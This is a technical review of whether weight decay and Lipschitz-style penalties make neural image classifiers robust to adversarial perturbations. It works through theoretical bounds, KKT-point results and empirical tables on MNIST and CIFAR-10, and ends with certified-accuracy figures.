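A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and a matrix W stretches a vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, ‖W‖₂. So if the input moves by a Euclidean distance of ε, the output of the first layer moves by at most ε‖W₁‖₂, the output of the second by at most ε‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂, and so on. The Lipschitz constant of the network, its steepest slope anywhere, is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms.

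Weight decay acts on the sum of squared weights, S, which is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. A spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean. For M layers this gives

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_M‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_M‖_F ≤ (S/M)^(M/2)

With one layer, the last expression is √S, the Euclidean norm of the weights, as in the linear theorems. With two layers, it is S/2. If the slope of the loss is at most 1, as for the hinge and logistic losses, training a two-layer network on the average loss plus (ε/2)S minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss at radius ε. This penalty is weight decay with strength λ = ε. The penalty in the linear theorems was the unsquared norm, ε‖w‖₂, and under their conditions it matched the worst case exactly instead of only bounding it from above.

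Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Wasserstein balls. With fixed labels, the smallest achievable worst-case expected loss is at most the minimum of

average training loss + ε·L·(product over the layers of ‖W_m‖ times the steepest slope of the layer's activation)

L is again the steepest slope of the loss. The product is easy to compute, whereas computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two ReLU layers.

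They also derive a second bound that replaces the product with a sum of the layers' norms, which is convex, and ε with some larger constant. This one is much weaker than it looks. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer network doubles the sum but quadruples the product, so no constant makes the sum cover the product at every choice of weights. The second bound therefore compares only the minimum values of the two problems. (Their training step for the spectral norm also contains a slip. It shrinks every singular value, which is the step for a nuclear norm penalty, whereas a spectral norm penalty shrinks only the largest ones.)

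Even the first bound is usually far too large to be informative. A two-layer network with 100,000 weights of typical size 0.05 has S = 250, so at ε = 0.1 the bound adds 12.5 to the loss. By comparison, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half has a logistic loss of 0.69.

### How the same function can have very different weights

In a network, unlike in a linear model, different weights can give the same function. For example, a unit with one input, a·relu(bx), computes the same function with weights (a, b) = (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), so any attack has the same effect in both cases. The sums of squares, however, are 2 and 100.01. The product of the layers' norms is 1 for both pairs, so only the last step of the bound, from that product to the sum of squares, is looser for the second.

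Weight decay removes this particular slack, because it favours the version in which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. For a two-layer network, if the decay includes the biases, minimising S/2 over all such rescalings gives

Σ |vⱼ| · ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖₂

Weight decay on a two-layer network penalises a sum of lengths, one for each unit, and like the Lasso it tends to favour solutions with few active units.

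Units can also cancel each other out. The network 100·relu(x) − 100·relu(x) is zero everywhere, so no attack can change its output, yet its layers have norms of 1.41 and 141, with a product of 200. Weight decay would remove this slack too, by shrinking both units' weights to zero.

The bound can also be loose even when the weights are as small as the function allows. Suppose each of ten layers has 100 units and copies its input, which a ReLU does for positive numbers. The network then copies its input too, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its squared weights sum to 1,000, and no ten-layer network can compute this function with a smaller sum. The bound is (1,000/10)⁵, or ten billion. The product of the spectral norms is exactly 1, so the error comes entirely from measuring the layers by their squared weights.

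Normalisation layers remove the link between robustness and the size of the weights just before them. Such a layer subtracts the mean of the values it receives and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights and biases just before it become ten times smaller, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the output does not change (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Weight decay can therefore make those weights and biases much smaller while barely changing the function.

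Weight decay on these weights can still affect training. Dividing the weights by ten multiplies their gradient by ten, so a step of plain gradient descent changes their direction much more. Their size doesn't affect the trained network's output, so decay can affect robustness only through this change in training.

### Small weights that choose the fragile network

The bound is one-sided, so it doesn't establish whether networks with small weights tend to be robust in practice. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) found settings in which small weights are associated with non-robustness.

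One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how. Each of the 10,000 training points has 10,000 entries. Point i has the value 100 in entry i and zero elsewhere, and half the points belong to each class. Two networks each have one unit per point. Each unit in the first network has a weight of 0.02 on its point's entry and a bias of −1, while each unit in the second has a weight of 0.01 and no bias. In both, a unit's outgoing weight is its point's label, and every training point gets a margin of exactly 1.

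In the first network, each training point switches on its own unit and leaves all the others at −1, so an attacker has to change an entry by 50 to switch on another unit. In the second, all the other units are exactly at zero. If the attacker adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 entries that belong to the other class, each of that class's units switches on slightly, and together they change the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of only 2.8.

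A third network has even smaller weights. It uses one unit for each class, with a weight of 0.01 on each of the 5,000 entries of that class. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights that can be reached by rescaling the units.

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Lipschitz constant | Distance from a training point to zero output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, bias −1 | 20,004 | 2 | 50 |
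| One unit per point, no bias | 200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three networks, the one with by far the largest weights is the hardest to attack. It also has the largest Lipschitz constant, because that constant describes the slope where all the units are on at once, which is far from every training point. Near the training points, the network's output changes by only 0.02 per unit of distance. Robustness depends on this local slope, and keeping it small requires biases that add a lot to the total weight.

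Stronger weight decay would not make the network more robust. In a wide enough network, all the training points have the same margin at the optimum, by symmetry, so a stronger penalty shrinks the output without moving the decision boundary, much as rescaling does in a linear classifier.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Vardi and colleagues state their theorem for networks that satisfy the optimality conditions of the problem

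minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

where θ contains all the weights and biases. Minimising the norm under these constraints is the same as maximising the smallest margin relative to the norm. The problem is not convex, so, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) explains, researchers prove results about *KKT points*. These satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be true minima. The main condition is

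θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ)

where every λᵢ is at least zero, and is positive only for points with a margin of exactly 1.

Two kinds of training lead to these points. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) studied gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, called *gradient flow*, on the logistic or exponential loss without weight decay. They proved that once training classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of a KKT point. The result holds for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

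Explicit weight decay leads to the same main condition. Where the gradient of the summed losses plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² is zero, θ is the same kind of sum, with λᵢ equal to the steepness of the loss at point i divided by λ. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses these conditions to detect which examples a network was trained on, reports that weight decay gives the same final equations. In the limit of weak decay, only points at the margin contribute to the sum.

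The theorem assumes that the training points all have length √d, where d is the number of inputs, and are nearly at right angles to each other. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two points, there may be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) of them. Each class must contain at least a fraction c of the points. Then:

- A two-layer network with at least one unit per point can classify all m training points correctly and withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d.
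- In every two-layer network at a KKT point, whatever its width, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √d/(c√m) changes the class of every training point.

A single vector z, a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ, does this for the whole training set. The attacker subtracts z from the points of one class and adds it to the points of the other.

The proof subtracts z from a point of the positive class. By the main condition, every unit's weights are a combination of training points, so subtracting z cannot raise the input of any unit with a positive outgoing weight, and it raises the input of every unit with a negative one. Some of these negative units may be off at first, but the same condition limits how far below zero their inputs can be, because their biases are made of the same terms as their weights. The first part of the move brings those inputs up to zero, and the second part lowers the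 network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or less.

The condition allows about a third as many points as inputs when the data are exactly orthogonal, but only about a dozen points for random data with 10,000 inputs. Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this limit in their experiments, training networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, for d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the class of every point whose margin was close to the smallest. In the runs with larger training sets, at least 92% of the points had such margins. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

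The argument also depends on the loss. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Vardi and Shamir that, with squared error, no general penalty on the parameters describes which solution gradient flow reaches, even for a single ReLU unit. So for regression without explicit weight decay, these results don't show which network training will find.

### From training points to clusters

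A network cannot generalise from random labels, and an attacker cares more about new inputs than about training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations. Its data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster share a label. The training set only has to be somewhat larger than k, and it can be far larger than d.

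Every KKT point then classifies new inputs accurately. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes the predicted class of almost every new input, even though another two-layer network withstands perturbations of length √d/8. The same perturbation works, up to its sign, for all inputs and for all networks at KKT points. This matches observations that one perturbation can fool a real model on many images and that attacks on one model often work on another.

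Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparison with a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all k cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. This classifier gives every cluster a margin of about 1. Its weight vector has length √(k/d), because all k centres contribute, so a move of √(d/k) reaches the boundary. Networks at KKT points are nonlinear but still respond to all k centres, whereas the robust network responds to only one centre near any given input.

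When the clusters are tight, giving a new input the label of its nearest training point is both accurate and robust to perturbations of length proportional to √d, so the lack of robustness does not come from the data.

These guarantees are asymptotic. With 10,000 inputs and noise of standard deviation 1 in each, no number of clusters satisfies the paper's condition. If the standard deviation is 0.01 and the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, the condition allows 26 clusters.

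In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent from small random weights for a finite number of steps, without relying on KKT points. They proved that the weights of every unit approach a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres, as in the third network of the table. Their assumptions are even more demanding, with d at least of order k¹⁰, but they saw the same averaging in simulations with 10 clusters and 3,072 inputs.

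### Changing what the smallest weights compute

The preference for averages comes from both the norm and the ReLU, so changing the activation can reverse it. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) raise the output of each ReLU to a power p and divide it by ‖w‖^(p−1). For an input of length 1, the unit's output is then ‖w‖ times the p-th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, or zero if the cosine is negative. Doubling a unit's weights still doubles its output, but a larger p makes the unit respond much less to inputs that are not aligned with its weights.

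The effect on the weight norm is easy to work out. Suppose a class has K orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1, and the output at each centre must be 1. With a separate unit for each cluster, the products of incoming and outgoing weight lengths add up to K. A single unit along the average direction has a cosine of 1/√K with every centre, so it needs a product of K^(p/2). For six clusters:

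| Power p | Six separate units | One averaged unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14.7 |

The averaged unit has the smallest weights when p = 1, but the separate units do when p = 3. The same weight penalty therefore favours a fragile function in the first architecture and a robust one in the second.

Min and Vidal derive this threshold differently, from the direction in which units turn early in training. They prove that with K clusters in total, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations of about 1/√K (0.32 for ten clusters), while for p of 2 or more the classifier with separate units withstands almost 0.71. They only conjectured that training finds these two classifiers, though their simulations supported this. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLUs, in a slightly different setting with fixed outgoing weights. Their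 proof does not cover higher powers, which matter more for building robust networks.

On real data the reason for the improvement is less clear. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and higher powers gave more robust networks with slightly better clean accuracy. The theory suggests that the units would learn individual digits, but they did not.

More detailed labels can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues prove that if training uses the cluster labels instead of the two classes, gradient descent learns a separate direction for each cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks that had learned all ten classes were more robust at a two-class task than networks trained only on the two classes. Detailed labels alone do not guarantee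 robustness, since other networks fit the ten classes equally well and are still fragile.

### When the norm and robustness agree

In some problems the smallest weights give the most robust network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse perhaps the simplest one, with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The KKT point is unique up to scale and puts the boundary at zero, as far as possible from both points. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards zero, but for almost every starting point the boundary's distance from zero shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

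The delay comes from an imbalance in the starting weights. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, every step changes that unit's weight and bias by equal amounts, so the difference between their sizes remains. This difference matters less as the weights grow, but they grow only logarithmically.

Smorodinsky and colleagues study training without weight decay. Adding weight decay would remove this obstacle. Each step would also multiply the imbalance by 1 − ηλ, shrinking it geometrically. Both units would settle at the same finite size, with the boundary halfway between the two points.

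## Does weight decay make trained networks harder to attack?

In the constructed examples of the previous section, the smallest weights sometimes gave the most robust network and sometimes a fragile one, so the effect of weight decay on real data has to be measured. Weight decay usually adds a few percentage points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks. For networks trained only on clean data, the evidence that it helps comes mainly from handwritten digits.

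### Networks trained on clean data

An L2 penalty had made a logistic regression classifying 3s and 7s more robust, and Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) then tried the penalty on small networks in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. To test an earlier prediction that the damage from an attack grows in proportion to the width of the image, they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 pixels across to 56, 84 and 112, and attacked the trained models with perturbations of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm.

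A linear model on all ten digits classified 54% of the attacked images correctly at the original size. Without weight decay, this fell to about 18% at a width of 56 and 5% at 84. It stayed at 53% with decay of 0.01 at a width of 56, and at 52% with decay of 0.0225 at 84, while clean accuracy remained close to 92%.

They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers, with and without *batch normalisation* on one of them. Batch normalisation normalises a layer's values using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

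| Image width | Weight decay | Clean, no batch norm | Attacked, no batch norm | Clean, batch norm | Attacked, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 98.0 | 66.7 | 97.9 | 22.9 |
| 56 | none | 98.2 | 53.2 | 98.2 | 8.6 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 87.9 | 96.2 | 66.2 |
| 84 | none | 98.3 | 47.6 | 98.3 | 6.1 |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 97.0 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 65.1 |

The paper concludes that replacing batch normalisation with weight decay removes the link between image size and vulnerability. But by its figures, weight decay nearly removes the link even if batch normalisation stays. Batch normalisation lowers accuracy under attack by about 22 points at both image sizes.

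Much of the vulnerability that decay removed here probably came from enlarging the images. For the linear model, the researchers enlarged them by copying pixels. When four first-layer weights multiply identical copies of a pixel, the loss has the same slope in each weight, so training moves them by equal amounts and any random differences between their starting values remain. These differences cancel on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each copy separately. Only weight decay removes them. For the linear model at a width of 56, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.01, it would take roughly 23,000 steps to shrink them to a tenth of their initial size. The same applies to the weights on border pixels that are blank in every digit. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar but not identical, so networks trained on photographs should have less of this kind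 of vulnerability for decay to remove.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

Galloway and colleagues say that their tests are "not intended as a formal security evaluation". They scaled the images to unit variance, so a radius of 0.1 is about 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 in the test on 3s and 7s. The attack on the ReLU network took 100 steps of 0.001, so it changed a pixel by the full 0.1 only if every step went in the same direction. On another dataset, an attack with larger steps lowered accuracy by a further 4 or 5 points. Weight decay improved the networks without batch normalisation by 35 and 40 points, so a better attack of the same radius would probably reduce this gain but not eliminate it. A larger radius could change the result more.

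The study also tests larger networks on photographs, but in those experiments it varies batch normalisation, not weight decay. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network kept 52.9% accuracy under attack without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it. The attack radius was again small, about 2/255 on the usual scale. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) explains the effect of batch normalisation differently. A trained network normalises new inputs with averages stored during training, and attacked inputs no longer match those averages. If that is right, removing batch normalisation can help for reasons unrelated to the size of the weights.

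There is also indirect evidence against a large benefit at the usual radius of 8/255. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weight decay of 0.0005 as fairly widely used in deep learning, so many of the ordinary image classifiers that score close to zero under attack were presumably trained with some decay.

### Networks trained on attacked data

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, the 2018 paper with the logistic regression, also tests a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues appear to have trained this network adversarially with and without decay, so the test shows what decay adds to adversarial training but not whether decay can replace it. A decay of 0.001 usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy at radii below 16/255. Beyond that radius, the network without decay did better, though its accuracy had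 already fallen to about 15%.

The paper nevertheless favours weight decay, partly because this small network outperformed a much larger adversarially trained one under some other attacks. When the researchers randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, the small network with decay was 63.1% accurate and the large one 31.7%. But the two networks also differ in architecture and size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of decay. The small network did better with decay than without it at every proportion of swapped pixels tested.

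Pang and colleagues measured the effect of weight decay in larger networks. They trained two sizes of WideResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images attacked within a radius of 8/255, and changed only the weight decay. They tested the networks at the same radius with AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of attacks.

| Weight decay | Clean, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 | Clean, WRN-34-20 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-20 |
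|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | 86.21% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 86.73% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |

In both networks, the strongest weight decay gave almost 6 points more robust accuracy than the weakest, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Someone who tuned the decay on clean accuracy alone could easily miss this gain.

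The sensitivity also makes older comparisons between defences unreliable. Of the 21 methods whose settings Pang and colleagues list, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, originally used 0.0002. Raising this to 0.0005 increased its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points and put it back at the top of the public ranking for models trained without extra data. That ranking is now out of date, as the best score on RobustBench has risen from about 54% to almost 74%, but differences in weight decay can still distort comparisons between methods.

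A larger weight decay is not always better. With several other activation functions, such as ELU, a decay of 0.0005 made the models much worse, and Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 instead.

### Decay that adapts during training

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, let the decay change at every step. They set it to

λ = a‖g‖/‖w‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and a is a constant. The shrinkage λw then always has a times the length of g. With a = 0.022, their choice for CIFAR-10, the pull towards zero is always 2.2% as strong as the pull of the loss. (In practice they smooth λ slightly over successive steps.)

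They trained networks adversarially on six image datasets with a radius of 8/255, and compared the best adaptive setting with the best fixed decay from a search. They report relative gains of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100. In absolute terms, both are a little under 5 points:

| Dataset | Best fixed decay | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive | Gain in points |
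|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 84.31% | 87.08% | 45.19% | 50.03% | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 60.15% | 61.39% | 22.53% | 27.15% | 4.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 47.87% | 48.46% | 16.73% | 19.74% | 3.01 |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 92.04% | 93.04% | 44.16% | 47.10% | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00089 | 83.96% | 85.42% | 78.73% | 79.24% | 0.51 |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 90.98% | 90.39% | 32.35% | 39.22% | 6.87 |

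(For CIFAR-100 the paper's text gives a gain of 5.08 points, but only 4.62 matches its relative figure of 20.5%.)

The gain also depends on how long training lasts. Ghiasi and colleagues repeated the comparison with different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
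|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |

At 50 epochs the gain is 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. When each method uses its best number of epochs, the gains are 3.2 and 1.6 points, or about 6% to 7% in relative terms on both datasets. The headline 20% gain is therefore partly due to training the fixed-decay baseline for too long.

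The networks with adaptive decay also had much smaller weights. On CIFAR-10 their norm was 7.1, compared with 35.6 for the best fixed decay. This is weak evidence that small weights caused the robustness. WideResNets normally contain batch normalisation, so much of the difference in size may not affect the network's output.

### Protection or less overfitting?

In a linear model, a norm penalty helps by limiting the damage any allowed perturbation can do. Weight decay could also raise robust accuracy by reducing *robust overfitting*. Late in adversarial training, a network often keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Pang and colleagues report that Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this thoroughly in 2020, and that early stopping alone matched the gains from almost all the improvements to adversarial training proposed by then.

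Ghiasi and colleagues observed the pattern the overfitting explanation predicts. With a small decay, accuracy on attacked validation images stopped improving and then fell. A large decay prevented this, but the network fitted the attacked training images less well. The worse training fit alone does not show which explanation is right, since adding any penalty to a loss worsens the fit to that loss.

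The results for different training lengths are more informative. With the best fixed decay, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as training grew longer, even though the researchers used held-out images to choose when to stop. Adaptive decay helped least in the shortest runs, where there was least time to overfit. Pang and colleagues' results fit this too. Raising the decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points in ordinary adversarial training of 110 epochs, but only 1.1 and 1.4 points in two faster methods that trained for 15 and 24 epochs. (The faster methods also generate their attacks differently, so length may not be the only cause.)

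Adaptive decay also reduces memorisation when there is no attacker. When Ghiasi and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training images, adaptive decay improved test accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 on CIFAR-10.

One of Pang and colleagues' experiments counts against a pure overfitting explanation. They lowered the learning rate of the networks with weak weight decay at epoch 40 instead of 100, just before overfitting began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with a decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust, so the late fall in accuracy can't be the whole cause. Overfitting in a broader sense could still explain the difference, because accuracy on attacked training images can rise above accuracy on attacked test images long before test accuracy starts to fall.

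If weight decay mainly protected against attacks of a given radius, its best value should depend on that radius. The best fixed decay was 10,000 times larger on Flowers than on SVHN, with the same radius and architecture. On SVHN it was practically zero, so ordinary decay hardly helped there. When Ghiasi and colleagues raised the radius from 2/255 to 16/255, the best decay on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.00089 to 0.00119, while on CIFAR-100 it roughly quadrupled. Adversarial training already protects at the chosen radius, so the theory doesn't predict an exact relation here. Still, in these results weight decay looks more like a setting to tune for each dataset than a limit on the attacker's perturbation.

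### Effects on the course of training

Decay may also work by changing how a network trains, as it does for weights just before a normalisation layer. *Cautious Weight Decay* cites several recent analyses in which decay serves more to speed up and stabilise training than to penalise large weights.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, measured one such effect. As training proceeds, the loss usually becomes more sharply curved with respect to the weights, until the training steps begin to overshoot. Weight decay slowed this increase in all their networks. In fully connected networks, strong enough decay also made the curvature settle below the expected level, at about 80 instead of 100 in one case. But a network whose loss is flat with respect to its weights can still be sensitive to its inputs.

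*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how densely the linear pieces of a network's function are packed around the input data. Late in training, this density falls while robustness to adversarial examples improves. In a small network trained on MNIST, the density fell earlier when weight decay was stronger. These are correlations, and they don't show how much robust accuracy a given amount of weight decay adds.

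The effect of decay also depends on the learning rate, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. On the smaller WideResNet, Pang and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 45.79% for AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 52.19% for gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.1. If they kept the decay at its default of 0.0005, AdamW shrank the weights by only about 0.2% over the whole run. Such weak decay could explain AdamW's lower accuracy, which is close to the 46.43% that gradient descent reached with the weakest decay, but so could the change of optimiser.

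*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together, under two kinds of attack on models whose weights are secret. A *transfer* attack prepares the perturbation on a substitute model, while a *query* attack repeatedly tests inputs on the target itself. In the paper's main results, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. The same change in training can thus help against one attack and hurt against another, so a benefit of weight decay against AutoAttack may not carry over to both transfer and query attacks.

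*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares two penalties on the change in weights during fine-tuning of BERT, an older transformer language model. One uses the nuclear norm of that change, and the other uses its squared Frobenius norm, much like ordinary weight decay. With up to 60% of the training labels replaced at random, the nuclear norm gave higher accuracy on every dataset, by up to 4.59 points. The result supports the idea that penalties on weights limit memorisation, but the experiment tested wrong labels, not attacks on inputs.

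### An experiment to separate the explanations

The clearest test would prevent the network from memorising its training images. For each of several weight decay values, researchers could adversarially train the same network once on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and once on a stream of synthetic images that never repeat. Matching a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 would take 10 million synthetic images, which is feasible because the leading model on RobustBench trained on 300 million. They would then run AutoAttack on training images and on new images from the same source.

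If weight decay only reduces overfitting, its benefit should disappear when no image repeats during training. If it also limits the network's sensitivity, some benefit should remain, and networks trained on clean data with weight decay should be more robust than those trained without it at the same clean accuracy.

To test how weight decay affects training, the researchers could train a network without decay, hold the length of the weights before each normalisation layer fixed, and adjust the learning rate so that the direction of these weights changes as fast as it does with decay. If this network is as robust as the one trained with decay, the benefit came from the size of the training steps, not from a penalty on the weights.

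## Do penalties on sensitivity work better than penalties on weights in deep networks?

Weight decay limits the sum of the squared weights, a poor guide to how far an attack can move a network's output. Several methods limit that movement directly. Some cap how much each layer can stretch its input, which bounds the network's sensitivity everywhere. Others penalise sensitivity only near the training data. So far, penalties near the data have given higher accuracy under attack, while caps on every layer make it possible to prove that no attack of a given size succeeds.

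### Limits on how much each layer stretches

The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral norm regularisation, a 2017 method by Yoshida and Miyato, therefore adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared spectral norms to the loss. The *power method* estimates each norm by starting from a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by the weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ, rescaling it to length 1 each time. If W has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and the starting vector points halfway between the axes, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. The penalty shrinks only the largest singular value of each layer, whereas weight decay shrinks them all.

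The penalty in Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks (2017) pulls every singular value of a weight matrix W towards 1 rather than zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this penalty as (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F², where I is the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on the penalty changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The ten-layer network that copies its input has squared weights that sum to 1,000, but its Parseval penalty is zero because all its singular values are already 1.

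Training usually leaves time for only a few of these steps after each update, so the singular values end up close to 1 but not exactly 1. Later designs enforce the limit exactly. Some divide W by its spectral norm. Others compute W as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is a matrix of unrestricted parameters. This makes W orthogonal for every θ, so it preserves all lengths.

Penalising spectral norms does not reliably make a network robust. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, applied Yoshida and Miyato's penalty to CIFAR-10 networks. It had almost no effect on the networks' sensitivity around test images and gave little protection against attacks. Using ten rounds of the power method per step instead of one made no difference. Roth and colleagues argue that bounding sensitivity over the whole input space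 mostly affects regions without data. An ideal classifier would be flat around each class and change sharply between classes, but the penalty discourages sharp changes. Their seven-layer network also used batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it, so the penalty may have shrunk many weights without changing the network's function.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

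Suppose a network gives each class a score, and the vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in Euclidean length. An attack δ then moves this vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of the top class over another class is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that contains one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros. That vector has length √2, so the attack reduces the lead by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

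‖δ‖₂ < (top score − second score) / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*, which takes one pass through the network to compute. It is a margin divided by a measure of size, like the distance from a point to a linear classifier's boundary, but here the true distance to the boundary can be longer. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

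A large margin gives little robustness without a small L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an attack of length 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Training still has to produce useful margins. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced in 2018, subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. No attack of length ε can reduce the correct class's lead by more than this, so the result is an upper bound on the loss under attack. The SVM with a separate budget for each point used the same construction, with ε‖w‖_* inside the loss, but in that linear case it gave the exact worst case. If L is fixed at 1, the network cannot reach the required margin just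 by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

### How much accuracy can a network certify?

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Among Lipschitz-bounded networks, the best results for 2025 and 2026 come from BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, and from LipNeXt. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report these figures for CIFAR-10, in per cent, with all radii in Euclidean length:

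| Network | Generated training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. At 36/255, the gain over the best earlier result is half a point, since BRONet with generated images had already certified 40.7%, although Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points. At a radius of 1, they report a gain of 8 points over a network about 40 times smaller.

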